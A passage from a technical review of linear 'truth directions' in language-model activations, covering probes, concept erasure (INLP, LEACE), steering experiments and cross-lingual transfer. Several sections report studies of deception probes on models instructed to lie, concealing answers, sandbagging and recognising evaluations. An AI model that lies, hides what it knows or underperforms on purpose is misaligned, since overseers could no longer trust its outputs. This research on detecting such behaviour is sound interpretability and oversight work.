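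This probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 in all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction reversed. Both teams had trained on prompts that call for false answers, so that can't explain the difference. This probe was tested on personas set by a one-line prompt and questions with clear factual answers, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used longer conversations on subjects that included the model's own consciousness. The probes also read different tokens: one read the end of the reply and the other read the word "Yes" or "No". Testing each probe on the other team's prompts would help show whether long conversations change the readout or the two teams measured different things.

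The evidence so far favours coexistence for lying instructions and brief roles, at least in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The question is still open for long conversations. Training a new probe inside such a conversation wouldn't settle it if each question has only two answers and the role always gives the wrong one, because the new probe could again be detecting the role's answer and reversing it.

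Questions with three possible answers avoid this problem. Suppose a role prescribes "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia. If the model now represents "Melbourne" as correct, its activations should mark both "Canberra" and "Sydney" as wrong. If it still represents "Canberra" as correct while preparing to answer "Melbourne", some direction should separate "Canberra" from the other two, and that direction should also identify the correct answer on topics the probe wasn't trained on. Including "Sydney" also guards against a probe that detects only association.

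## Can a context-general component be isolated?

Some probes in the last section worked in contexts where others failed, which suggests that activations contain a component that represents truth regardless of context. Researchers have tried to isolate such a component by averaging directions over contexts, fitting a regression, training a single probe on all contexts together, and repeatedly training a probe and erasing the direction it learns. All these methods return a direction even if the contexts have nothing in common, so it is hard to tell whether that direction is general.

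### Averaging and regression

Researchers can average the directions d_c from each context, assuming that the context-specific components cancel. They did in Vicidomini's data, where the average of the affirmative and negated directions worked on negated facts, whereas the affirmative direction alone flipped on them. Every fact appeared in both forms, so the two contexts had equal weight.

Averaging directions with unequal weights can produce a direction that fails in one context. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, d_1 = (1, 2) and d_2 = (1, −2), and their equal-weight average, (1, 0), works in both contexts. Suppose a researcher instead pools the statements, with 80 percent from context 1 and half of the statements in each context true. The difference between the means of the true and false statements is then (1, 1.2). Its dot product with d_2 is −1.4, so in context 2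 false statements score higher on average than true ones. This happens whenever context 1 supplies more than 62.5 percent of the statements.

Pooling causes a different problem if the share of true statements varies between contexts. Suppose half the statements are affirmative and half are negated, but 80 percent of the affirmative ones are true and only 20 percent of the negated ones. Then 80 percent of the true statements are affirmative, compared with 20 percent of the false ones. The difference of means therefore includes 60 percent of the vector from the average negated activation to the average affirmative one, which has nothing to do with truth.

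Even with balanced data, a single direction loses information if the truth direction varies a lot. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a probe that could use every dimension. On common facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of often obscure facts and common misconceptions, the single direction had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap on the mixture to the truth direction differing between kinds of material.

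Regression is another way to estimate a general direction. Bürger and colleagues fit activations with a truth term, τ t_G, and a truth-by-context term, τ p t_P. With balanced data, t_G matches the general direction found by averaging, but only because p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. If p were 0 for affirmative statements and 1 for negated ones, the equation would fit equally well, but the vector multiplied by τ alone would be t_A, the affirmative direction. The coding of p, rather than the fit, therefore determines which vector is treated as general.

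The result also depends on what τ labels. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, τ is the answer the prompt calls for, so t_G is a direction for that answer rather than for truth. t_G also includes the effect of any contextual factor that never varies in the data.

### One probe for every context

Training a single logistic regression on a mixture of contexts assumes less, because the regression looks for any direction that separates true from false throughout the mixture, whether or not the contexts share a component. The all-domain probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* succeeded, but Ying and colleagues trained it on every domain, so it's unclear whether it would work in a new one.

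When a probe does badly in a new context, the reason is also hard to identify. The contexts may share nothing, or the training data may have led the probe to rely on the wrong features. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguished between these explanations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.606.

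They then reduced the role-playing activations to their top 100 principal components and searched for a subset that would transfer better. They chose the components using labelled examples from the new dataset, but still fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data. With about 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to about 0.83. So the role-playing activations varied along directions that worked for sandbagging, but the original probe had combined them with others that didn't.

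Finding those components without data from the new context was much harder. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast would generalise. Choosing components this way closed 78 percent of the gap on one insider-trading dataset but only 25 percent on sandbagging. The search selected a different subset of components for each dataset, so it doesn't show that one direction works for all of them.

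### Iterative projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing properties such as gender from the vectors that represent words.

1. Train a linear classifier for the property and call its direction w.
2. Remove each vector's component along w, by replacing x with x − (w·x / |w|²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

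Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along the earlier directions. In one experiment, a linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, although a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that removing a single direction, the difference of means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. By contrast, Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

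INLP can find several "truth directions" even when true and false statements differ on average along only one. Suppose the average difference is (2, 0), and within each class both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Logistic regression finds a direction proportional to (1, −0.5), with an AUROC of 0.95. Removing it leaves an average difference of (0.4, 0.8), so the next classifier finds the perpendicular direction (1, 2), with an AUROC of 0.70. Removing the direction of (2, 0) instead would have left nothing for a linear classifier to find.

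### Least-squares erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection is enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same average activation. With two classes, an eraser therefore only has to remove the difference between the averages. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does this while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For two classes its formula reduces to

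r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference of means, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance. The numerator in square brackets scores an activation along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that logistic regression finds for bell-shaped data. The formula then subtracts a multiple of δ. LEACE thus reads the concept along one vector and removes it along another, whereas INLP uses the classifier's vector for both.

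To erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so damage to unrelated features can change where a concept seems to matter.

LEACE can fail to erase a concept if the concept's direction depends on context. In the two-dimensional example with equal numbers of statements, the pooled difference of means is (1, 0). Erasing it removes the general component but leaves the part that flips between contexts, d_1 = (0, 2) and d_2 = (0, −2). A probe trained on the pooled data is then at chance, but a probe trained on context 1 alone has an AUROC of 0.92 in context 1 and 0.08 in context 2.

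He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when LEACE is fitted to pooled data from two groups, the concept remains linearly readable in at least one group whenever its directions in the two groups are not parallel. They found this in all four vision models they tested on photographs of faces. In hospital X-rays, a standard check on the pooled data suggested that LEACE had hidden whether a patient had a chest tube, but this was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their remedy is to erase the concept's direction in every group, which removes at most two dimensions for two groups. The algebra applies equally to language models.

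Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that gender could be unreadable across a whole dataset of biographies but readable among nurses alone. In some experiments, they trained each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession.

### What erasure found in Llama-3.3-70B

Ying and colleagues adapted INLP into "Stratified INLP" to look for truth directions at both ends of their spectrum. In the first stage, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains together and removed its direction. This gave five mutually perpendicular directions that were accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

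They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truths. Including the first five, the total number of shared directions is 14 in the paper's main text but 22 in its appendix. In the second stage, they ran INLP separately within each domain. Most of the resulting directions were highly accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

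These results are good evidence that truth-related information remains in a domain after the shared directions are removed. Some of that information may come from quirks of the dataset, such as a word that appears more often in its false statements. The number of directions is less informative because INLP can split one difference into several perpendicular directions, as the example above shows. Finding five general directions therefore doesn't imply that the model represents truth in five separate ways. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal erasure method and chose it because it produces many accurate directions.

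To look for directions shared by some types of truth but not all, they used LEACE to erase one type at a time and retrained the probes. On the erased type, every probe fell to chance. This had to happen, because LEACE gives true and false statements of that type the same average score along any direction. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so no two types rely on exactly the same direction. Transfer between the remaining types survived for some pairs but failed completely for others, so erasing one type had removed something that certain other types shared.

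The team also fitted a model of how many dimensions each combination of domains shares. It assigned the most dimensions to combinations of three to six domains, rather than to all domains or a single one. However, the model can't represent a direction that flips between domains, because it only allows a shared direction to help transfer. It also penalises the total number of dimensions, which favours sharing.

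### Why success on the training contexts proves little

Even if each direction is shared by only three to six domains, a single probe can work in every domain it was trained on by combining several of these directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility.

Such a combination exists whenever the directions d_1, …, d_k are linearly independent, because the k equations w·d_c = 1 then have a solution.

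For example, suppose a concept has directions (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (−1, 0, 2) in three contexts. The average of the first two is (1, 0, 0), which has a dot product of −1 with the third. But w = (1, 0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with all three. The table adds a fourth context that was not used to choose either vector.

| Context | Direction | Dot product with (1, 0, 0) | Dot product with w = (1, 0, 1) |
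|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| 4, left out | (1, 0, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The vector w looks general on the first three contexts, but it doesn't rely on the same coordinate in all of them. In contexts 1 and 2, the score depends on the first coordinate. In context 3, the first coordinate pushes the score in the wrong direction, but the third outweighs it. In context 4, the third coordinate pushes the score in the wrong direction, so the score flips.

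Noise limits how well w can separate true from false statements. If statements scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, w has an AUROC of 0.69 in each of the first three contexts, compared with 0.94 for a probe fitted to context 1 alone. AUROC falls much further when two directions are nearly opposite. With d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (−1, 0.1), the solution is w = (1, 20). Its AUROC is 0.51 because it depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, which barely differs between true and false statements.

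A probe that is very accurate across many contexts provides some evidence of shared structure. Suppose nine contexts had perpendicular directions of equal length, each strong enough for its own probe to reach an AUROC of 0.998. A single probe could then reach at most 0.83 in all nine. The all-domain probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did better than that in most domains, which is hard to explain if the domains share nothing. But this comparison assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations hardly vary in most directions, so a probe may be able to combine unrelated signals with much less loss of accuracy.

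### Leaving out a kind of context

There is reason to expect a direction to work in a new context if it captures a shared component, but not if it only combines unrelated signals. Testing on contexts left out of training is therefore much more informative than testing on new examples from familiar contexts. The result depends on how different the new context is from the training contexts.

*Rift* (2026) shows why testing a probe on a new topic may not be enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, deception probes trained on one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But all three datasets used the same template, and the probes may have learned that instead of deception. *Rift* notes that a different format of deception would be a stricter test.

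Wording also mattered in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which looked for a direction separating two framings of moral questions. When the researchers tested the probe on each of four question sources after leaving that source out of training, it was at least 90 percent accurate on three of them. But classifiers that saw only word frequencies scored 100 percent on the original kind of question, so vocabulary alone could explain a high score there. On questions rewritten to avoid the original templates, these classifiers fell to 50 and 44 percent, while the probe scored 59 percent and simple keyword matching scored 75 percent.

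*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several methods on unfamiliar kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the network. "Truth and polarity" is a two-dimensional probe modelled on Bürger and colleagues' work.

| Kind of lie | INLP | Truth and polarity |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.73, 0.80 |
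| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.41, 0.55 | 0.41, 0.61 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.32 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The averages combine successful transfer on one kind of lie with a strong reversal on another, which makes the probes look as if they detect nothing. Probes trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93, so lies and honest replies were separable, though these probes had the advantage of reading the activation after a follow-up question about deception. Neither INLP nor the truth-and-polarity plane isolated a component that transferred across these lies. A denial of knowledge can also be a literally false statement, so the difference between lying and stating a falsehood doesn't explain the reversal.

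*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with concealment as the held-out context. On questions with two options, a probe scored 0.985 when trained and tested on trials in which the model hid the right answer. It could have reached that score by identifying the model's answer and choosing the other one. When the researchers trained it on honest trials and tested it on concealing ones, it fell to chance. A second method passed this test. It subtracts the average activation over a question's options before looking for a direction, which leaves only the differences between the options.

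That direction also transferred between subjects. When fitted on questions about hazardous knowledge, it identified the right option on 81.5 percent of general exam questions and 90 percent of a set of science questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In this case, a direction for correct answers held across changes in both topic and honesty, but finding it required a particular way of reading the activations.

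Two results from earlier sections also pass this kind of test. Bürger and colleagues' t_G worked on kinds of text that were not used to fit it, and the best probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* worked on personas though it wasn't trained on any.

### How the general component depends on the sample of contexts

Even a successful test shows only that a direction is general across a certain range of contexts. If researchers add contexts or change the weights, the average d_c changes, and so does the g they report.

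Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how large this effect can be for directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested, rather than for truth directions. Noël wrote six prompts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical task text in each. Each pair gave one direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations for its two prompts. The study used ten instruction-tuned models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

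Directions computed from the same pair of prompts on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly, so collecting more tasks wouldn't have revealed that the direction depends on the choice of prompts.

The variance in these directions was 27.3 percent common to all pairs, 39.9 percent specific to the evaluation prompt, and 31.5 percent specific to the deployment prompt. If the directions have similar lengths, these shares imply the following cosines.

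| What two pairs of prompts share | Implied cosine |
|---|---|
| The evaluation prompt | 0.67 |
| The deployment prompt | 0.59 |
| Neither prompt | 0.27 |

The average over all combinations of different pairs is 0.37, which matches Noël's measurement. But two research groups writing their own prompts would share neither, so 0.27 is closer to what they should expect.

To estimate how well an average recovers the common part, we can treat the prompts as random draws from a large population and define g as the average direction over that population. A direction from a single pair would have a cosine of about 0.52 with g. The average over all 36 pairs would reach only about 0.83, because the pairs reuse the same six evaluation prompts and six deployment prompts. Reaching 0.95 would take about 24 prompts of each kind.

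The choice of prompt can also change a study's conclusions. Noël correlated the probe's score with the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of prompts, so a researcher who used only one pair could have concluded that larger models are either better or worse at recognising evaluations.

Truth directions may be less sensitive to wording, since Poulis and colleagues found similar directions for different requests to judge a statement. But statements without such a request gave a very different direction, so g would still depend on how many prompts of each kind a researcher included.

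### A defensible procedure

These problems suggest a procedure for isolating a general component and testing whether it is one.

1. Choose the contextual factors in advance, such as polarity, instruction, role and language, and write each statement in every combination of them. If two factors always change together, no method can separate their effects. Use many wordings for each instruction or role, because a single wording gives a direction of its own.

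2. Make half the statements true in every combination, give the combinations equal weight, and include cases where the true answer isn't the expected one. Read the activation at the same token each time. When Vicidomini left out the final full stop, the last token was the answer word itself. The advantage of a full probe over a single direction then fell from 0.094 to 0.016 in AUROC, which made truth look almost one-dimensional.

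3. Find d_c separately in each combination before averaging, and report the cosines between them. Report the AUROC for each combination as well, since an average near 0.5 can hide a flip.

4. Leave out one type of context at a time and use only the others to choose the layer, fit the direction and set its sign. Leaving out a type means excluding every role, for example, not just one of several. Then compare the result with a probe trained on the left-out type, to tell a missing truth signal from one that lies along a different direction.

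5. Repeat the whole analysis with the true and false labels shuffled within each combination. This content-free control shows what score the method gives a meaningless direction. Vicidomini's control averaged 0.588 at the best layer, far below the actual score of 0.938. Noël's control did much better by comparison, reaching between 70 and 116 percent of the scores that an earlier study had reported for evaluation awareness. One reason is that the test prompts for "evaluation" and "deployment" used such different words that a classifier could separate them from word counts alone, with an AUROC of 0.993. A word-count classifier should therefore be part of the control, tested on the same left-out contexts as the probe.

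## Does the model use the general component?

A direction can pass every test in this procedure and still have no effect on the model's output. A probe needs only a difference between the activations for true and false statements, but that difference can't affect the output unless it lies along a direction that later layers respond to.

### Why a readable direction may do nothing

The game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an unusually clear case of information that a probe can read at the final layer but the model doesn't use there. In the main version, the prompt assigns a letter to each value of the secret bit, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters change from trial to trial. At the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, a probe could still read the true bit perfectly. But the only step after that layer is the fixed conversion of the activation into next-token probabilities. A direction for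 "the bit is 1" would favour the same letters on every trial, so it can't help the model pick the letter that means 1 on a particular trial. The true bit probably mattered in earlier layers, since the model needs it to report the opposite.

Let m be the model's score for outputting "True" minus its score for "False". Let v be the gradient of m with respect to the activation, which measures how strongly m responds to each coordinate. Adding a small multiple α of a direction d to the activation changes m by about α(v·d). Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but later layers respond only to the second coordinate, so v = (0, 1). A probe along (1, 0) separates the statements, but adding (1, 0) to the activations does not change the output.

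Steering can even have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference-of-means direction separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A hand-picked detection direction did better, reducing fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent without causing refusals on questions about real entities. The directions that most affected refusals were nearly perpendicular to those that detected invented entities.

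### Adding, removing and swapping

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper on directions for languages, gives a compact formula for steering. Applied to truth, with a direction d of length 1, it replaces the activation h with

h + αΔd

where Δ is the average gap between true and false statements along d. At α = 1, the average false statement scores as high as the average true one. Removal is the projection step of INLP, which leaves every statement with the same score along d. Researchers then repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

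Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether it can influence the output, but a large addition may push the activations outside their normal range and work through a pathway that ordinary text never triggers. Removing the direction tests whether the model depends on it, though the output may not change if the activations hold the same information along another direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that removed the information probes had found and measured the effect on behaviour. How well a probe read a property didn't predict how much the model depended on it.

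A third option is to replace part of an activation with the same part from another example. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) does this for inferences that contain negations. It replaces only the part that lies in a chosen subspace and leaves the rest unchanged, which keeps the inserted values within their normal range. For comparison, it does the same with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. It also includes examples whose answer should stay the same, because a subspace could otherwise pass the test by carrying over the other example's answer.

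Random vectors are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they lie mostly outside the few dimensions in which activations vary, and later layers may respond very little to changes outside those dimensions. A difference of means computed from shuffled labels and rescaled to the same length would be a harder test. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also compares how far steering shifts the probability of correct words with how far it shifts the probability of random words.

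### True-or-false judgements

In the best-known intervention on truth, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement by the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements in another dataset. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

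| Source of the direction | False statements shifted towards "TRUE" | True statements shifted towards "FALSE" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative only | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

*MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, reproduced the second row with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

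The first two rows are the best evidence that a model uses a component shared by affirmative and negated statements. In Bürger and colleagues' notation, the direction is 2(t_G + t_P) in the first row and 2t_G in the second. Leaving out t_P made the intervention more effective, even though the test statements were affirmative and t_P also points from false to true for such statements.

The number comparisons gave the opposite result, probably because the averaged vector was too short. In this model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions, so most of the difference cancels in the average. In LLaMA-2-70B, where the two kinds of statement share a direction, including "smaller than" statements hardly changed the scores. A general component may therefore exist but be too short to have much effect at its natural size.

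The direction in the last row separates probable from improbable text, and as a probe it does worse than chance on some true-or-false datasets. Yet it moved false statements almost as far as the affirmative city direction did. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the experiment can't show which of them the model was responding to.

Adarsh and colleagues report even larger effects in an appendix. They steered four models along difference-of-means vectors and counted how often the answer switched between true and false. In Mistral and SmolLM, at least 98 percent of answers switched on every dataset, with and without a passage of context. In Llama, 100 percent switched in every case but one, where 71 percent did. In Qwen, the share ranged from 11 to 100 percent. These figures are for the layer and strength that produced the most switches, and the appendix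 gives no figures for random vectors. They also fitted each vector on the dataset they tested it on, so the results show that models respond to dataset-specific directions, which may not be general.

### From a premise to the next statement

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth of one sentence affects the next through the truth direction. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations of premises labelled correct in the prompt towards "false", by the average distance between true and false statements. They then measured the position of the next sentence, the hypothesis, along the same direction.

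Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, while hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. If attention had only copied the added vector to later tokens, the probabilities of both kinds should have changed the same way. The model therefore seems to combine the premise's position along the direction with the relation between the two sentences. The direction from logistic regression had the smallest effect, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

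For comparison, changing a premise's label from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the output of one difference-of-means probe from 0.85 to 0.59 for hypotheses that followed from it. The direction thus seems to carry only part of the premise's influence. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect only with a probe, so it may not have changed the model's answers.

### Which parts of a probe matter

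A probe's direction can mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B, using Bürger and colleagues' TTPD probe and prompts that tell the model to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly each one affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

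Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and random features 1 percent. The shared features had an advantage, because the team had chosen them partly for their influence on the output. The comparison between 6 and 1 percent is more informative about the probe, because it shows that most of what the probe reads has little effect on the answer, though more than random features have.

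Of 800 answers, 86 flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, and the model's accuracy didn't rise above its original 40 percent. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal, but removing features that make the model more likely to output "True" would have the same effect.

### A fixed direction with a changing effect

The effect of a direction that the model uses may still vary, because v can change with context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts, just before the model replies, whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". They fitted it on general factual questions, asked both on their own and after the opposite-day conversation. Steering along this direction with no earlier conversation made the model lean towards "Yes" on questions about chakras. After the conversation about chakras, the same steering made it lean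 towards "No". On questions about the model's consciousness, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

So a push in a fixed direction may not have the same effect later in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues read the factuality directions in the main part of the study from the answer itself, and this experiment doesn't show whether the model uses those directions. A direction that makes "Yes" more likely on every question may represent agreement rather than truth.

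### Steering answers to factual questions

Two studies steered models while they answered questions rather than judged finished statements. Cho and colleagues used a direction for correct answers on TruthfulQA. Steering towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 percent, and steering the other way raised it to 61 percent. Random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 points and perpendicular ones by 0.3. Because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. Swapping experiments suggested that the effect is confined to at most five dimensions. These results show that the model uses a direction for correctness at one layer, but they don't show that the direction is general.

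Ying and colleagues compared general and domain-specific directions directly, using those from their two-stage erasure procedure. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a fixed multiple of each direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

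The 14 domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the right answer. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

### Why the general direction might fail

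These effects are small. If the right answer starts out twice as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 raises the ratio to 2.10 and a change of −0.07 lowers it to 1.86. The paper gives results for only one steering strength and none for random directions, so it's hard to judge whether the 0.12 difference between these changes is meaningful. The team acknowledges that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

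Ying and colleagues suggest that the test favours factual directions. SimpleQA is about facts, as are many of the datasets used to find the domain-specific directions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. They point out that the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the gap even more than the general one. This is only indirect evidence, because the procedure removes the general directions before it looks for specific ones. The sycophancy direction is therefore perpendicular to the general direction and can't be part of it.

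They also propose that the general direction is a blend of domain-specific directions, and that only these affect the output. The same geometry rules out a blend of the specific directions they steered with, though the general direction could still blend other domain-specific parts that the first stage removed. But for small pushes the effect α(v·d) is additive, so a blend of helpful parts should help. Blending can therefore explain a weak effect, but not a harmful one unless some of the parts are harmful.

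Alternatively, this test might not be able to detect a general truth signal even if the model uses one. Steering adds the same vector whichever answer the researchers are scoring. If that vector marks whatever the model is processing as true, it should make both right and wrong answers more probable, which is roughly what happened. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, by contrast, the aim was to mark a false statement as true. A model might use a general direction to judge statements but not to recall answers.

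### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could refit the general direction without the sycophancy data by taking the difference of means in each remaining domain and averaging the results. The model should then judge statements from the fitted domains and from a domain left out of the fit, while the experimenter pushes its activations both ways along the direction. Each push should be scaled to the natural gap between true and false statements, and its effect compared with that of an equally long push along a direction computed from shuffled labels.

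| Explanation | Effect in domains used for the fit | Effect in a domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a shared component, and the sycophancy data obscured it | Larger than the controls | Larger than the controls |
| The direction is a blend, and the model uses only its domain-specific parts | Larger than the controls | Same as the controls |
| The model doesn't use the direction, or the earlier effects were noise | Same as the controls | Same as the controls |

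Removing the refitted direction would then test whether the model depends on it. If it does, the model should become worse at telling true statements from false ones, even in the left-out domain, and removing a control direction should have a much smaller effect.

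## Do concept directions hold across languages?

Nearly all the truth directions described so far come from English text. A direction that works for every topic, instruction and role in English could still fail in Arabic or Vietnamese. Translation is a demanding test of a general component because it changes almost every word of a statement but not whether it is true.

### Offset and angle

If language is the context, the truth direction in language ℓ is d_ℓ = g + s_ℓ, and a statement's activation is roughly

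a ≈ μ_ℓ + τ d_ℓ / 2

where μ_ℓ is the average activation in that language and τ is the truth label, as before. Languages can differ in μ_ℓ, the language's offset, which moves the threshold, or in the angle of d_ℓ, which affects the ranking.

Suppose activations for true English statements average (1, 0) and those for false ones average (−1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. A probe that thresholds the first coordinate at 0 has an AUROC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84 percent. The table applies this English probe to three invented languages, each with activations that average (4, 4).

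| Truth direction compared with English | Average true statement | Average false statement | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy after subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | (5, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.92 | 50% | 84% |
| Turned by 60° | (4.5, 4.9) | (3.5, 3.1) | 0.76 | 50% | 69% |
| Turned by 90° | (4, 5) | (4, 3) | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The probe labels nearly everything true in all three languages. Subtracting the mean fully repairs the probe in the first language, but it can't restore the ranking in the other two. That would take a rotation, which can't be determined from the means alone.

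### Removing the language

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) examined XLM-R, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing words. Its activations cluster by language family along some axes, while other axes encode a token's position and part of speech in the same way across languages. Both kinds of axis stay fairly stable from layer to layer.

*Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) gives a method for removing the directions along which languages differ. It averages the vectors for each language, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences between these averages. It then removes every vector's component along those directions. The averages of k languages differ along at most k − 1 directions, so the method discards little of a space with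 thousands of dimensions.

Because the method uses only averages, it doesn't correct a truth direction that differs between languages, and it can make the problem worse. In the 90-degree case above, the English average is (0, 0) and the other language's average is (4, 4), so the method removes the direction (1, 1). The average true statement then moves to (0.5, −0.5) in English and (−0.5, 0.5) in the other language. A probe refitted to English would have an AUROC of 0.84 in English and 0.16 in the other language. This case is extreme because removing one direction from a two-dimensional example leaves only one dimension.

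Researchers can also steer a model with a language vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, vectors from nearby languages gave higher average accuracy than vectors from distant ones. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found the same pattern for a vector trained in one language and used in another. Concept directions might therefore transfer better between languages that a model represents similarly.

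### Sentiment, topic and grammar

Directions for several other concepts point roughly the same way in different languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) computed topic vectors in Aya-23-35B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Llama-3.1-70B. Vectors for the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

Sentiment directions seem even closer across languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared single-language directions with a multilingual one, averaging the cosines over all layers. In Llama-3.2, the cosine was above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian, and 0.970 for Javanese, the language with the fewest resources. In Qwen-3, it was 0.985 for Chinese and 0.937 for Javanese.

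Comparing each language with a multilingual direction makes the languages look more alike than comparing them in pairs. If k equally long directions all have a cosine of c with one another, each has a cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k) with their average. If the multilingual direction were an average over five languages, a cosine of 0.937 with it would correspond to a cosine of about 0.85 between pairs, which is still close agreement.

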